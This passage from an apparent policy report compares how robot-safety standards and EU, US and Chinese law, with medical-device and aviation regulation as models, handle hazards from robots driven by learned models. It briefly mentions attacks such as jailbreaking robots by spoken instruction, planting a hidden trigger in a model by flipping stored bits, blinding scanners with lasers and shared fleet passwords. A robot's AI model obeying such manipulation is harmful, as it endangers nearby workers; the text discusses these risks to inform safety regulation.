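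The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 uses this research to define a class of robots that are safer by construction. The moving parts of a Class I robot's arm weigh no more than 10 kg, and the robot can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second and exert no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg object. It must meet all three limits without help from a safety function. All other industrial robots are Class II.

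Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every area of the body in the Mainz study. Pressure also matters, because the same force hurts more on a smaller area. Spread over half a square centimetre, 50 newtons gives 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below the threshold. However, the researchers found that the standard gives two different minimum contact areas. Part of its test method specifies half a square centimetre, while a table specifies one square centimetre, which halves the pressure for a given force.

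Class I robots need only performance level b for their safety functions, since a failure of a slow, weak arm should do little harm. But the Class I limits describe the bare arm. If the arm held a blade that touched someone over a hundredth of a square centimetre, 50 newtons would produce 50 times as much pressure as the bare arm would. The integrator might then need a higher performance level than the robot can provide. Ferraro and colleagues describe a stop command that passes through a level b robot and a level c gripper. If the failure rates of the two parts are unknown, the whole chain can reach level b at most.

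The warehouse robot far exceeds the limits for Class I. The mass of an arm's base counts if the base moves, so Ferraro and colleagues expect most mobile robots to be in Class II. The warehouse robot weighs 90 kg, moves at six times the Class I speed limit, and carries boxes that weigh 98 newtons, not counting any force from the arm pushing them.

A robot that could hurt someone on contact can slow down or stop before it reaches them, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. The distance at which it starts braking has to account for the person's own movement. The warehouse robot's scanner triggers when a person is two metres away. If the robot brakes evenly from 1.5 metres per second to a stop in one metre, it takes 1.33 seconds and stops short of a person kneeling at that distance. But a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.1 metres in that time,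 so the robot would need to start braking when they are 3.1 metres away.

ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and applies "collaborative" only to applications, because the arm alone does not determine whether working beside it is safe.

### Attacks, wheels and legs

ISO also added cybersecurity requirements to the 2025 edition, though only where security affects an industrial robot's safety. The standard therefore covers an intruder who removes an arm's speed limit, but probably not one who only watches staff through the robot's camera.

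ISO 10218-1 covers a warehouse robot's arm, but it excludes the hazards of travel when the arm is part of a mobile platform or driverless truck. The maker needs another standard to cover the risk of the robot driving into a kneeling warehouse worker. In the United States, ANSI/RIA's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2020) sets requirements for such machines. ISO's working draft on industrial mobile robots leaves driverless industrial trucks to an existing standard and self-balancing robots to another draft.

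Both parts of ISO 10218 apply to workplaces that are closed to the public. A robot that carries towels around a hotel would come under ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use but not medical or industrial ones. The current edition dates from 2014, and its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in the final approval stage in mid-2026. The replacement bases its requirements on the conditions in which robots and people come into contact, and adds material on functional safety.

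Humanoids and robot dogs need their own rules because they may fall over when they lose power. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control and any use outside industry. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project that began in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

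The French trade site Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that checked five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots in September 2026 and found none had been published. It also warns buyers that the same humanoid may come under one standard on a production line and another as a service robot, so they need to decide its use before asking whether it complies. That decision is difficult when a robot is marketed as able to do almost anything.

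### What EU law will require from January 2027

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive. It states the results manufacturers must achieve and mostly leaves the method to them.

Several of its requirements would apply to accidents like those in the injury records. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The driverless forklift that lowered its forks onto a dock coordinator in Washington State would probably not meet this requirement. If a machine is likely to jam, the maker must provide what people need to clear it safely. The machine must not drop anything it is holding. It is less clear whether this rule covers a box that the robot has left on a leaning pallet, since the robot has already let go of it, but makers also have a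 general duty to take precautions against falling objects.

Two provisions deal directly with attacks. Software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements must be "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to its software, authorised or not. Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.

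The other provision requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The wording isn't limited to computer networks, so it could cover a laser aimed at the scanner or a stranger's spoken instructions. But a maker could argue that an attack wasn't reasonably foreseeable. After the Yarbo lawnmowers, a maker would struggle to argue this about an attack through a password that every machine shares, but would have a much better case if an intruder planted a trigger in a model by changing a few stored bits.

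The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so its rules do not cover an intruder who only spies. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. Robot vacuums like those that strangers took over in 2024 are therefore probably outside the regulation entirely.

Control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must also not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. The maker of the warehouse robot therefore has to define its task. Defining it as "follow instructions" would give an assessor almost nothing to check. Defining it as "place boxes of up to 10 kg no higher than 1.8 metres" would rule out adding a box to a two-metre stack, but also some of the work the owner bought the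 robot to do.

The rules on updates are light. A "substantial modification" requires a fresh assessment, but the definition covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan, so it excludes planned updates to the fleet's model. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new protective devices that alter the safety controls or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the fleet's owner retrained the model and the arms began to leave boxes on the edges of shelves, the change might not qualify, because neither kind of measure would fix the problem.

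Before sale, makers must still assess the hazards they can foresee from behaviour that evolves as intended. For five years after each upload, the machine's log must also show which version of the safety software it received. The log would help an investigator find out which version a robot was running when it hurt someone, but nobody has to examine the new version before it reaches all 500 robots.

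### Which learned components need an outside examiner

For most machines, the maker assesses the product and signs a declaration of conformity. For six categories, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to be involved in the assessment. Two of these categories concern machine-learning systems, sold separately or built into a machine, that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". When the system is built in, the requirement applies only to that system and not to the rest of the machine.

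The warehouse robot's brakes do not depend on its VLA model, so the model does not ensure a safety function, and the maker can assess the robot without a notified body. If the maker replaced the laser scanner with a learned vision system that detects people, that system would probably need outside assessment.

Examiners have limited time, so it is sensible for them to focus on the last safeguard before a collision. The rule also gives makers a reason to keep braking separate from the learned model, and that separation protects people from many of the model's mistakes. But a braking circuit cannot prevent the arm from leaving a 10 kg box on the edge of a shelf. The model alone determines where the box goes, and no outside examiner has to check the model.

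The regulation also does not define "self-evolving". A maker could argue that a model with fixed weights does not evolve, since it behaves the same way until somebody installs an update. A regulator might reply that the rule was written for behaviour learned in training. If the maker is right, even a learned system that detects people could avoid outside assessment.

Some woodworking machines can face stricter assessment rules than walking humanoids. Makers of certain hand-fed circular saws must use a notified body unless they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standard yet fully covers a walking humanoid, but humanoids are not on the list of machines subject to this rule. Their makers can therefore do the assessment themselves, unless a self-evolving system performs a safety function.

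The Commission can change the list, but it must consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how often they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs with those that need a notified body if, for example, harmonised standards are missing or existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Robots with VLA models seem to meet both conditions, though the Commission would first have to find that the risk is serious.

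The Commission would have to make that judgement partly from accident data for at least the previous four years. This record will be short for robots that have only just reached the market, and it would be of little use for assessing the risk of a rare attack on a whole fleet. The Commission must also consider other relevant information, so it does not have to wait for injuries, but a maker that opposed the change could cite the lack of injuries.

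### Why machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems. A learned component is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product containing it needs outside assessment. The rules address problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. They would have applied to machinery directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

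The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from one section of an annex to another. Only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, makers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

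*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains the intended benefit. A company that makes both a machine and its learned safety component should no longer have to assess the component under one law and then the whole machine under another. Parts of the machinery industry had lobbied for simpler compliance, arguing that it would make European firms more competitive.

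In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objections to taking machinery out of the AI Act. They argue that the change fragments the rules and leaves workers waiting for protections whose content nobody knows. They think standards can fill the gap for a while but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They also point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. The change is harder to justify because the 2026 regulation itself lists some of these, such as letting companies include AI risks in their existing risk management.

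The unions' complaint about delay is weaker. The high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply to machinery when it was removed from their scope. The same regulation postponed those rules until 2 August 2028 for other products, so machinery faces no extra delay if the Commission meets its deadline. But Parliament and the Council have two months to object to the Commission's text, which they can extend by two more. The Commission therefore needs to finish by the start of June 2028, and preferably by the start of April. If it is late, the requirements could apply to other products but not yet to machinery.

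Ståhl and Romani also claim that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is mostly true of subjects such as training data quality but too strong as a general statement. In their example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake, leaving no record that would show the driver or a safety representative why. From January 2027, a self-evolving system of this kind will need outside assessment, and the machine will have to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The unions still have a point, because the law provides these records only for national authorities that need to check compliance and gives the driver and the safety representative no right to see them.

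The definition of "safety component" that lawmakers adopted in 2026 covers any component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. That clearly includes AI-assisted braking, which the unions worry a narrower definition could exclude. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, which might include the warehouse robot's VLA model. But the model would be high-risk only if the robot needed outside assessment. The requirements due in 2028 may therefore not apply to it, for the same reason that the notified body does not assess it.

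### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law from 2024, sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, whether or not they are machines. It can therefore apply to a robot vacuum that the Machinery Regulation leaves out, and to security flaws that let an intruder spy on a family without physically endangering anyone.

Both 2024 laws apply to a high-risk AI system that is also a digital product. If the system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the maker's declaration covers them. Similarly, under the Machinery Regulation, authorities presume that a machine certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme meets the rules on protection against corruption and on control systems, as far as the certificate covers them.

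A certificate might show that the fleet's server requires strong passwords and that each robot checks where an update came from. These protections would deal with some of the worst attacks, those that reach all 500 robots at once. The certificate would not show that the robot can cope with a laser aimed at its scanner or a stranger giving it orders from the next aisle, so the maker would still have to address both as part of machine safety.

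### The United States and China

American law puts the main duty for robot safety on employers rather than manufacturers. According to *Introduction to robot safety standards*, OSHA deals with robot incidents under a general rule on guarding machines and the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. ISO and ANSI robot standards are voluntary, but regulators and courts use them as a benchmark.

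This has the advantage that employers must still consider hazards in the aisles where the robot works, even if its maker has a certificate for it. The drawback is that it covers only "recognised" hazards. Everyone in the trade knows that a robot arm can crush someone who enters its cell. It would be harder to show that employers should have known how a particular model responds to the phrase "somewhere out of the way", especially if only its maker had tested it.

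A different agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, oversees household robots. It can seek the recall of a dangerous product, but most consumer products do not need its approval before sale.

Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, who runs Agility Robotics, wants American policy on humanoids to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards. Agility has a commercial interest in this approach because it would help write the standards and already has a humanoid working in warehouses. Still, specialists can usually revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law, though ISO took 14 years to replace the 2011 edition of ISO 10218.

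China has moved faster on humanoids. In 2026 its market regulator approved six national standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and platforms for simulated testing. None is specifically about injuries or security. The perception standard is recommended, not compulsory, and covers function and performance so that buyers can compare products. Better perception should prevent some accidents, but a high score does not show how often a robot will fail to detect a person.

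A draft guideline from China's industry ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). They would cover safety governance, ethics and testing. The draft also calls for a unique identifier for humanoid robots, which could make accidents easier to trace. However, humanoids may be deployed before the standards apply. In June 2026 the ministry helped launch a programme that aims for regular use of humanoids in typical settings by the end of the year, three months before the six approved standards take effect.

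### The five causes under each regime

The table below shows how each set of rules applies to the five possible causes of the picker's broken collarbone. "General duty" means the rules require a safe result but give no method for addressing that cause.

| Regime | Worn-out part | Software bug | Functional insufficiency | Foreseeable misuse | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1 (machine controls) | Yes, with a maximum failure rate | Yes, through rules for developing software | No specific requirements for AI | Partly, including defeated safeguards | No |
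| ISO 10218 (industrial robots, but not their driving) | Yes | Yes | General duty | Yes | Yes, where it affects safety |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | General duty | Yes | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, due by August 2028 | Not the main subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Security flaws only | No | No | Yes, for digital products |
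| US workplace law | Employer's general duty | Employer's general duty | Only if employers recognise the hazard | Employer's general duty | Unclear |
| China's six humanoid standards, from April 2027 | No separate standard | No separate standard | Partly, through perception and planning | No separate standard | No separate standard |

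## What does medical-device regulation suggest?

Medical-device regulators require more evidence for devices that could do more harm. They treat most user mistakes as design problems and expect companies to deal with security flaws before anyone gets hurt. Robot regulators could copy much of this, but medical-device rules are based on the assumption that each device has a narrow purpose and benefits the same person it puts at risk, and neither is generally true of a robot that takes spoken orders in a warehouse.

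### Device classes

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages, can go on sale without prior FDA review. Makers of Class II devices, such as infusion pumps and the da Vinci surgical robot, usually have to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, through a procedure called 510(k). Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers, must supply evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device itself is safe and effective. The EU has a similar scheme and requires an outside examiner for every device above its lowest class.

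A device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III under American law, and its maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower class by showing that lighter controls would be enough. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, by contrast, makers can usually assess a new kind of machine, such as a walking humanoid, themselves. The medical default seems better suited to robots with VLA models, because their injury record is too short to show how dangerous they are. The drawback is that the maker of a harmless new product has to spend time and money showing that it is safe.

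Approval by similarity, known as 510(k), is the weakest part of the American system. Each new device may differ only a little from the last, but after several generations the newest may have little in common with the one that doctors originally tested. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached American patients through 510(k) without a clinical trial, and the company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. A committee of the Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k) in 2011, but the FDA kept it.

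Similarity would be an even poorer guide to the safety of robots with learned behavior. A new warehouse robot could have the same chassis, arm and scanner as an older one and differ only in its model weights, yet it might leave boxes on the edges of shelves ten times as often. An assessor could reasonably reuse the older robot's evidence about braking, but would learn almost nothing from the older robot about where the new one puts boxes.

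### ISO 14971, step by step

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, is the main risk-management standard for medical devices. ISO notes that companies can apply the standard's process to other products, so the invented warehouse robot can serve as the example here. Unlike the general machinery standard, ISO 14971 counts damage to property and the environment as harm.

In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who headed the group that revised the standard, describes its six-step risk management process. The manufacturer writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies hazards and estimates their risks, reduces the risks that are too high, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable as a whole. Before sale, it checks that it has carried out the plan. After sale, it collects information from users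 and returns to the earlier steps if something has changed.

The risk assessment starts with the intended use. For a medical device, this typically covers the disease, the patients, the users, the place of use and how the device works. Stating these clearly lets the maker distinguish correct use from misuse. "Follow instructions" would again be too vague as an intended use for the warehouse robot.

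Next, the maker looks for hazardous situations, which are circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. It can calculate the probability of harm by multiplying P<sub>1</sub>, the chance that the hazardous situation occurs, by P<sub>2</sub>, the chance that it then leads to harm.

Suppose the robot leaves one box in 10,000 hanging over the edge of a high shelf above a busy aisle (P<sub>1</sub>), and one in 500 of those boxes falls on someone before anybody moves it (P<sub>2</sub>). The chance of injury is 1/10,000 × 1/500, or one in five million per box. If each robot places 30 boxes an hour, the fleet places 60 million a year and injures 12 people. A better model might halve P<sub>1</sub>, and a raised lip along the shelves might halve P<sub>2</sub>. Either change would prevent six injuries a year, but the lip would probably be cheaper and easier to test.

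The split also shows that testing the model alone can't establish P<sub>2</sub>. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* makes this point about cancer screening, where a missed tumour is a hazardous situation and the harm depends on how the disease develops. Similarly, a robot maker can count badly placed boxes in a laboratory, but P<sub>2</sub> depends on how many people walk down the customer's aisles. In a warehouse where P<sub>2</sub> was ten times as high, the same model would injure 120 people a year.

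In the online discussion *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary argues that the split between P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> is a teaching aid that nobody should use in practice. The split does seem useful for robots, because the maker can often measure P<sub>1</sub> and the owner is better placed to estimate P<sub>2</sub>. But it stops working during an attack, because an attacker who controls the arm can wait until a picker is standing under the shelf, which pushes P<sub>2</sub> close to one whatever the owner has estimated.

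### Acceptable risk and benefit

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not say what level is acceptable. The company's top management decides the policy behind the criteria, taking account of laws, other standards and the current state of the art. This gives the company wide discretion, so an outside assessor who checked only whether it had followed the process could miss criteria that allowed far too much risk.

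The maker reduces risk in the same order as a machine designer. If a risk is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, the maker may weigh it against the device's benefits. If the benefits don't outweigh the risk, the maker has to redesign the device, narrow its intended use or abandon the project. The maker therefore can't use a benefit to justify a danger it could practicably have removed, such as the driverless forklift's automatic restart.

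The maker also has to consider all the remaining risks together. If the warehouse robot had 20 hazards and each injured 0.2 people a year across the fleet, the same rate as the original braking failure, a reviewer might accept each hazard on its own even though together they would injure four people a year.

For a medical device, ISO defines benefit as a positive effect on someone's health, patient management or public health. A surgical patient accepts a small risk from the robot in the hope of a better recovery. Most of the warehouse robot's benefit is money for its owner, while the picker bears much of the risk. The robot may also spare her back from lifting heavy boxes, and an assessor could fairly count that as a benefit. Lower labour costs are harder to weigh against a broken collarbone, and device regulators have no method for doing so.

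### When is a mistake the maker's problem?

Usability engineering is the study of how people operate a device, including the mistakes they make. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. Van Vroonhoven explains that use errors count as part of normal use. A nurse who presses the wrong button, believing it is the right one, has made a use error, and the maker is expected to look for a way to prevent it.

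By this definition, the dock coordinator who didn't press the forklift's emergency stop also made a use error, so the maker would have to ask why the mistake was so easy to make.

Abnormal use is a deliberate act, such as reckless use or sabotage, that violates normal use and whose risk the maker has no further reasonable way to control through the user interface. The maker must still consider protection outside the interface, such as a physical limit on force. Van Vroonhoven says sabotage is usually outside risk management because nobody can reasonably foresee it, but makes an exception for hacking, which companies often can foresee.

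The definition of abnormal use therefore depends on what the interface could have done. A machine with buttons can do fairly little, but a robot that understands speech can ask a question, read an instruction back, show the supervisor a picture of the pallet or refuse. So a maker who wants to call a spoken command abnormal use first has to explain why none of these would have helped.

If a supervisor asks a robot to put one more box on a pallet without seeing that the stack is leaning, that is a use error and the maker's responsibility, because the supervisor expects the stack to stay up. A manager who tells a driverless forklift to skip its stability check because the shift is running late is acting deliberately. But the maker could easily have foreseen this and made the check impossible to skip by voice, so the manager's haste does little to excuse the design. A stranger who talks a robot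 into hitting somebody is committing sabotage, but after the published jailbreaks of robot dogs, a maker would find it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

Medical-device makers test for use errors by watching people from each user group carry out the riskiest tasks. The FDA recommends at least 15 people per group. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9<sup>15</sup>). If one in a thousand makes it, the chance is only 1.5%. A test of this size is good enough to find common problems, such as a confusing button, but it would miss nearly all of the thousands of rare misunderstandings that could occur with a robot that accepts open-ended speech.

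### How American law brings in attackers

Section 524B of the main American law on medical devices took effect in March 2023. It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Before selling such a device, the maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components, including any from other companies.

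FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) gives detailed but nonbinding advice on meeting these duties. It recommends two linked assessments, one for safety and one for security. The security assessment covers the whole system, including update servers, and the maker should assume that an attacker already controls the hospital's network. The maker also has to explain how the safety assessment accounts for security risks, and check that a precaution against one kind of risk doesn't create another. For example, a password on the warehouse robot's emergency stop would keep out intruders but might delay a colleague trying to save the picker.

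The FDA keeps the assessments separate because it thinks nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or models. Instead, it assesses exploitability, or how readily someone could use a flaw. The FDA thus agrees with Braband and Ladkin in the argument over whether attacks can have probabilities.

The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use suggests that the maker score how easily an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. The score depends on whether the attacker has to be nearby, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user has to do something first. The maker then rates the harm to the patient, for example on a scale from negligible (temporary discomfort) to catastrophic (death). It uses the two ratings to classify the risk as either "controlled" or "uncontrolled", with no category in between.

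A password shared by all 500 warehouse robots would score very badly on exploitability, because an attacker could use it from another country with no special skill. A laser attack on the scanner requires equipment, some knowledge and a line of sight. Either attack could break someone's bone, so both would get the same severity rating. The maker might call the laser risk controlled if the robot stopped whenever its readings looked implausible, but could hardly say the same about the password risk. A severity rating based on harm to one person also does not reflect whether an attack affects one robot or 500. The FDA addresses this elsewhere by asking makers how their design would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once.

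Failure-First wrote in March 2026 that device regulators generally leave hostile misuse out of their evaluations, and said the FDA's latest security guidance was from 2023. But the FDA had issued new versions in June 2025 and February 2026. The criticism is stronger for attacks that bypass computer networks. The FDA's 2016 definition of a threat involves harm through an information system, so it is unclear whether an attack using a laser or a stranger's voice would count as one.

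Privacy is also mostly outside the FDA's assessment. Its 2016 guidance does not treat the loss of confidential information as patient harm, though it encourages companies to protect that information. The EU's Machinery Regulation has a similar gap.

### The pacemaker recall

In August 2017 the FDA announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in American patients because of security flaws. The pacemakers were made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. The recall consisted of a software update that took about three minutes at a clinic, so surgeons did not have to remove the devices. BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), which reprints the notice, reports that an intruder with commercially available equipment could have drained the battery or changed the heart's pacing. After the update, any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker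 had to provide authorisation.

There were no known reports of harm to patients from the flaws. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that Abbott and the FDA knew of no attacks. One could still have gone unnoticed, since a drained battery could look like an ordinary fault. But an attack would have been difficult. According to *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the attacker had to be close to the patient and highly skilled, and nobody had published a ready-made tool.

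CISA's scores also show why the FDA wants severity of harm rated separately. The flaw that let an attacker drain the pacemaker's battery scored only 5.3 out of 10 on a general scale for computer vulnerabilities. That score may be fair for office equipment, but a drained battery could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker.

The update had risks of its own. In earlier updates, 0.003% of devices had stopped working completely and 0.023% had lost their settings. At those rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would make about 14 fail completely and 107 lose their settings. The FDA and CISA therefore told doctors to weigh the risk of a cyberattack against the risk of the update for each patient. If a cyberattack and a complete failure were equally dangerous, the update would be worthwhile only for patients whose chance of being attacked was higher than about one in 33,000,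 the rate of complete failure.

Nobody knew that chance, and the FDA says nobody can calculate it. A company can use exploitability ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, but a doctor can't use them to judge whether a fix is worth its risk. In practice, a failed update was less dangerous than an attack because a clinic could have emergency pacing equipment ready. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients got the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures.

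The same company also sold defibrillators with an ordinary battery defect. St. Jude Medical's *Premature Battery Depletion with Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (2016) warned doctors in October of that year that lithium deposits could short-circuit the battery. The company had sold 398,740 of the affected devices, and 841 had come back with the deposits. Fortune's *St. Jude Recalls Heart Devices Due to Battery Issue* (2016) linked the defect to two deaths. The pacemakers' security flaws were not associated with any deaths. Failure-First would predict this pattern, but the regulator acted on both problems.

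The defibrillators also had security flaws that an attacker could have used to drain the battery. Healthcare Innovation's *FDA Safety Communication* (2018) describes a single update that fixed these flaws and added a vibrating alert for rapid battery loss. The FDA meant the alert for battery loss caused by lithium deposits, but it might also warn a patient if an attacker were draining the battery. There were no known reports of harm from the security flaws.

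### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes to a device along with the device itself. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, but any significant change outside the plan still requires one. This suits machine-learning software, because the maker can retrain a model on new data without waiting months for approval each time.

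The EU's Machinery Regulation also has lighter rules for planned updates, but it exempts a change simply because the maker foresaw it. Under the American scheme, the regulator has agreed beforehand to the limits of the change and how it will be tested. For the warehouse fleet, an outsider would at least have examined how the maker would test new model weights before sending them to 500 robots.

Suppose the plan allows the maker to retrain the model to handle new types of carton, as long as the retrained model leaves no more than one box in 10,000 hanging over the edge of a shelf. If the model places 30,000 boxes without an overhang, the maker can be 95% confident that it meets the limit. Ten robots, each placing 30 boxes an hour, could do this in 100 hours. The shelves and boxes would need to vary as much as they do in customers' warehouses, or the result would be weak evidence of how the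 model performs there.

A plan is easier to write for software that does only one job. A program that looks for tumours in chest scans produces one kind of output, and its maker can test every version on the same labelled scans. Retraining a VLA model on new cartons, however, could also change how it responds to an instruction such as "somewhere out of the way". The maker would have to retest a broad sample of old instructions as well as the new cartons, and could still miss a change in how the model responds to an instruction outside that sample.

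### Reporting after sale

American device makers generally have 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. A similar rule for robots would probably cover a brake failure in which the robot missed a picker by a few centimetres, whereas OSHA's severe-injury reports leave out near misses.

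However, a malfunction means that the device did not meet its specifications or perform as intended. A robot that neatly places a box on a leaning pallet, as instructed, may have met its specifications and performed as intended. If robot regulators copied the rule unchanged, they might not receive reports of this kind of danger until a box hit someone.

The reports that do arrive are incomplete. For surgical robots, clinical studies found that malfunctions forced surgeons to change technique about four times as often as the FDA's database indicates. The FDA (2016) also warned that patients and doctors might not report dead defibrillator batteries, so nobody knew how many devices had the fault. Robot fleets could have more complete records of hours of use and emergency stops, because their software can log both automatically, but a bruise would still go unrecorded if the worker didn't report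 it.

ISO 14971 requires medical-device makers to actively look for information, including public information about similar products from other companies. A robot maker that followed it could not wait for its own customers to complain. For example, once the shared password on Yarbo's lawnmowers became public, the robot maker would have had to check whether its own fleet had the same flaw.

The FDA gives companies an incentive to act quickly on security flaws with uncontrolled risk. It does not intend to enforce one of its reporting rules if the company tells customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60 days, takes part in an information-sharing group and knows of no serious harm. Unitree took about four months to announce most of its fixes after researchers reported a wireless flaw in its robots in 2025.

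### Patients and pickers

Many medical devices have a trained professional between the machine and the patient. A surgeon watches the robot's instruments throughout the operation and can stop. Warehouse staff who work with robots may get an hour of training, and the person who gives a robot an order may not be able to see the person in danger. Devices that patients use at home, such as insulin pumps, are probably the better model for robots, because their makers have to design for people who are tired, distracted or ill.

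Doctors may also use an approved device for a purpose its maker never listed, relying on their own knowledge of the patient. A warehouse supervisor who gives a robot a new task has no comparable training. Regulators letting owners use robots as freely as doctors use devices would remove much of the protection that a narrow intended use provides.

A pacemaker has to keep working during an update and after an attack, whereas a low wheeled robot can usually stop. The robot's maker can update it while it is parked, test it in an empty aisle and restore the old software if something goes wrong. A robot maker would therefore have a much weaker case than Abbott for leaving a known security flaw unfixed on the grounds that the update might be dangerous.

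## What does aviation suggest?

Airliner regulators set stricter limits on how often a failure may happen, and require more careful software development, where the failure could do more harm. They handle electronic attacks in a separate process that uses the same severity ratings. Robot regulators could borrow both ideas, but the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show that the limits offer little protection when a manufacturer rates a hazard too low. The method also relies on trained pilots, qualified mechanics and slow updates, which most robot fleets lack.

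### How severity sets the target

*System Design and Analysis* (2024) is guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on showing that an airliner's systems are safe enough. The maker lists how failures could affect the aircraft and the people in or near it, then rates each effect by severity. The rating determines the highest acceptable probability of that effect and the software level under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software.

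| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10<sup>−9</sup> | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | About 10<sup>−7</sup> | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10<sup>−5</sup> | C | 62 |
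| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 10<sup>−3</sup> | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | None |

The strictest target is one failure in a billion flight hours. Regulators started from a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these, or 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the 10<sup>−7</sup> equally among them. The figure of 100 was a guess, so the target is less scientific than it looks.

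With rare exceptions, the FAA requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability. It also counts several failures as one unless the maker can show that they are independent.

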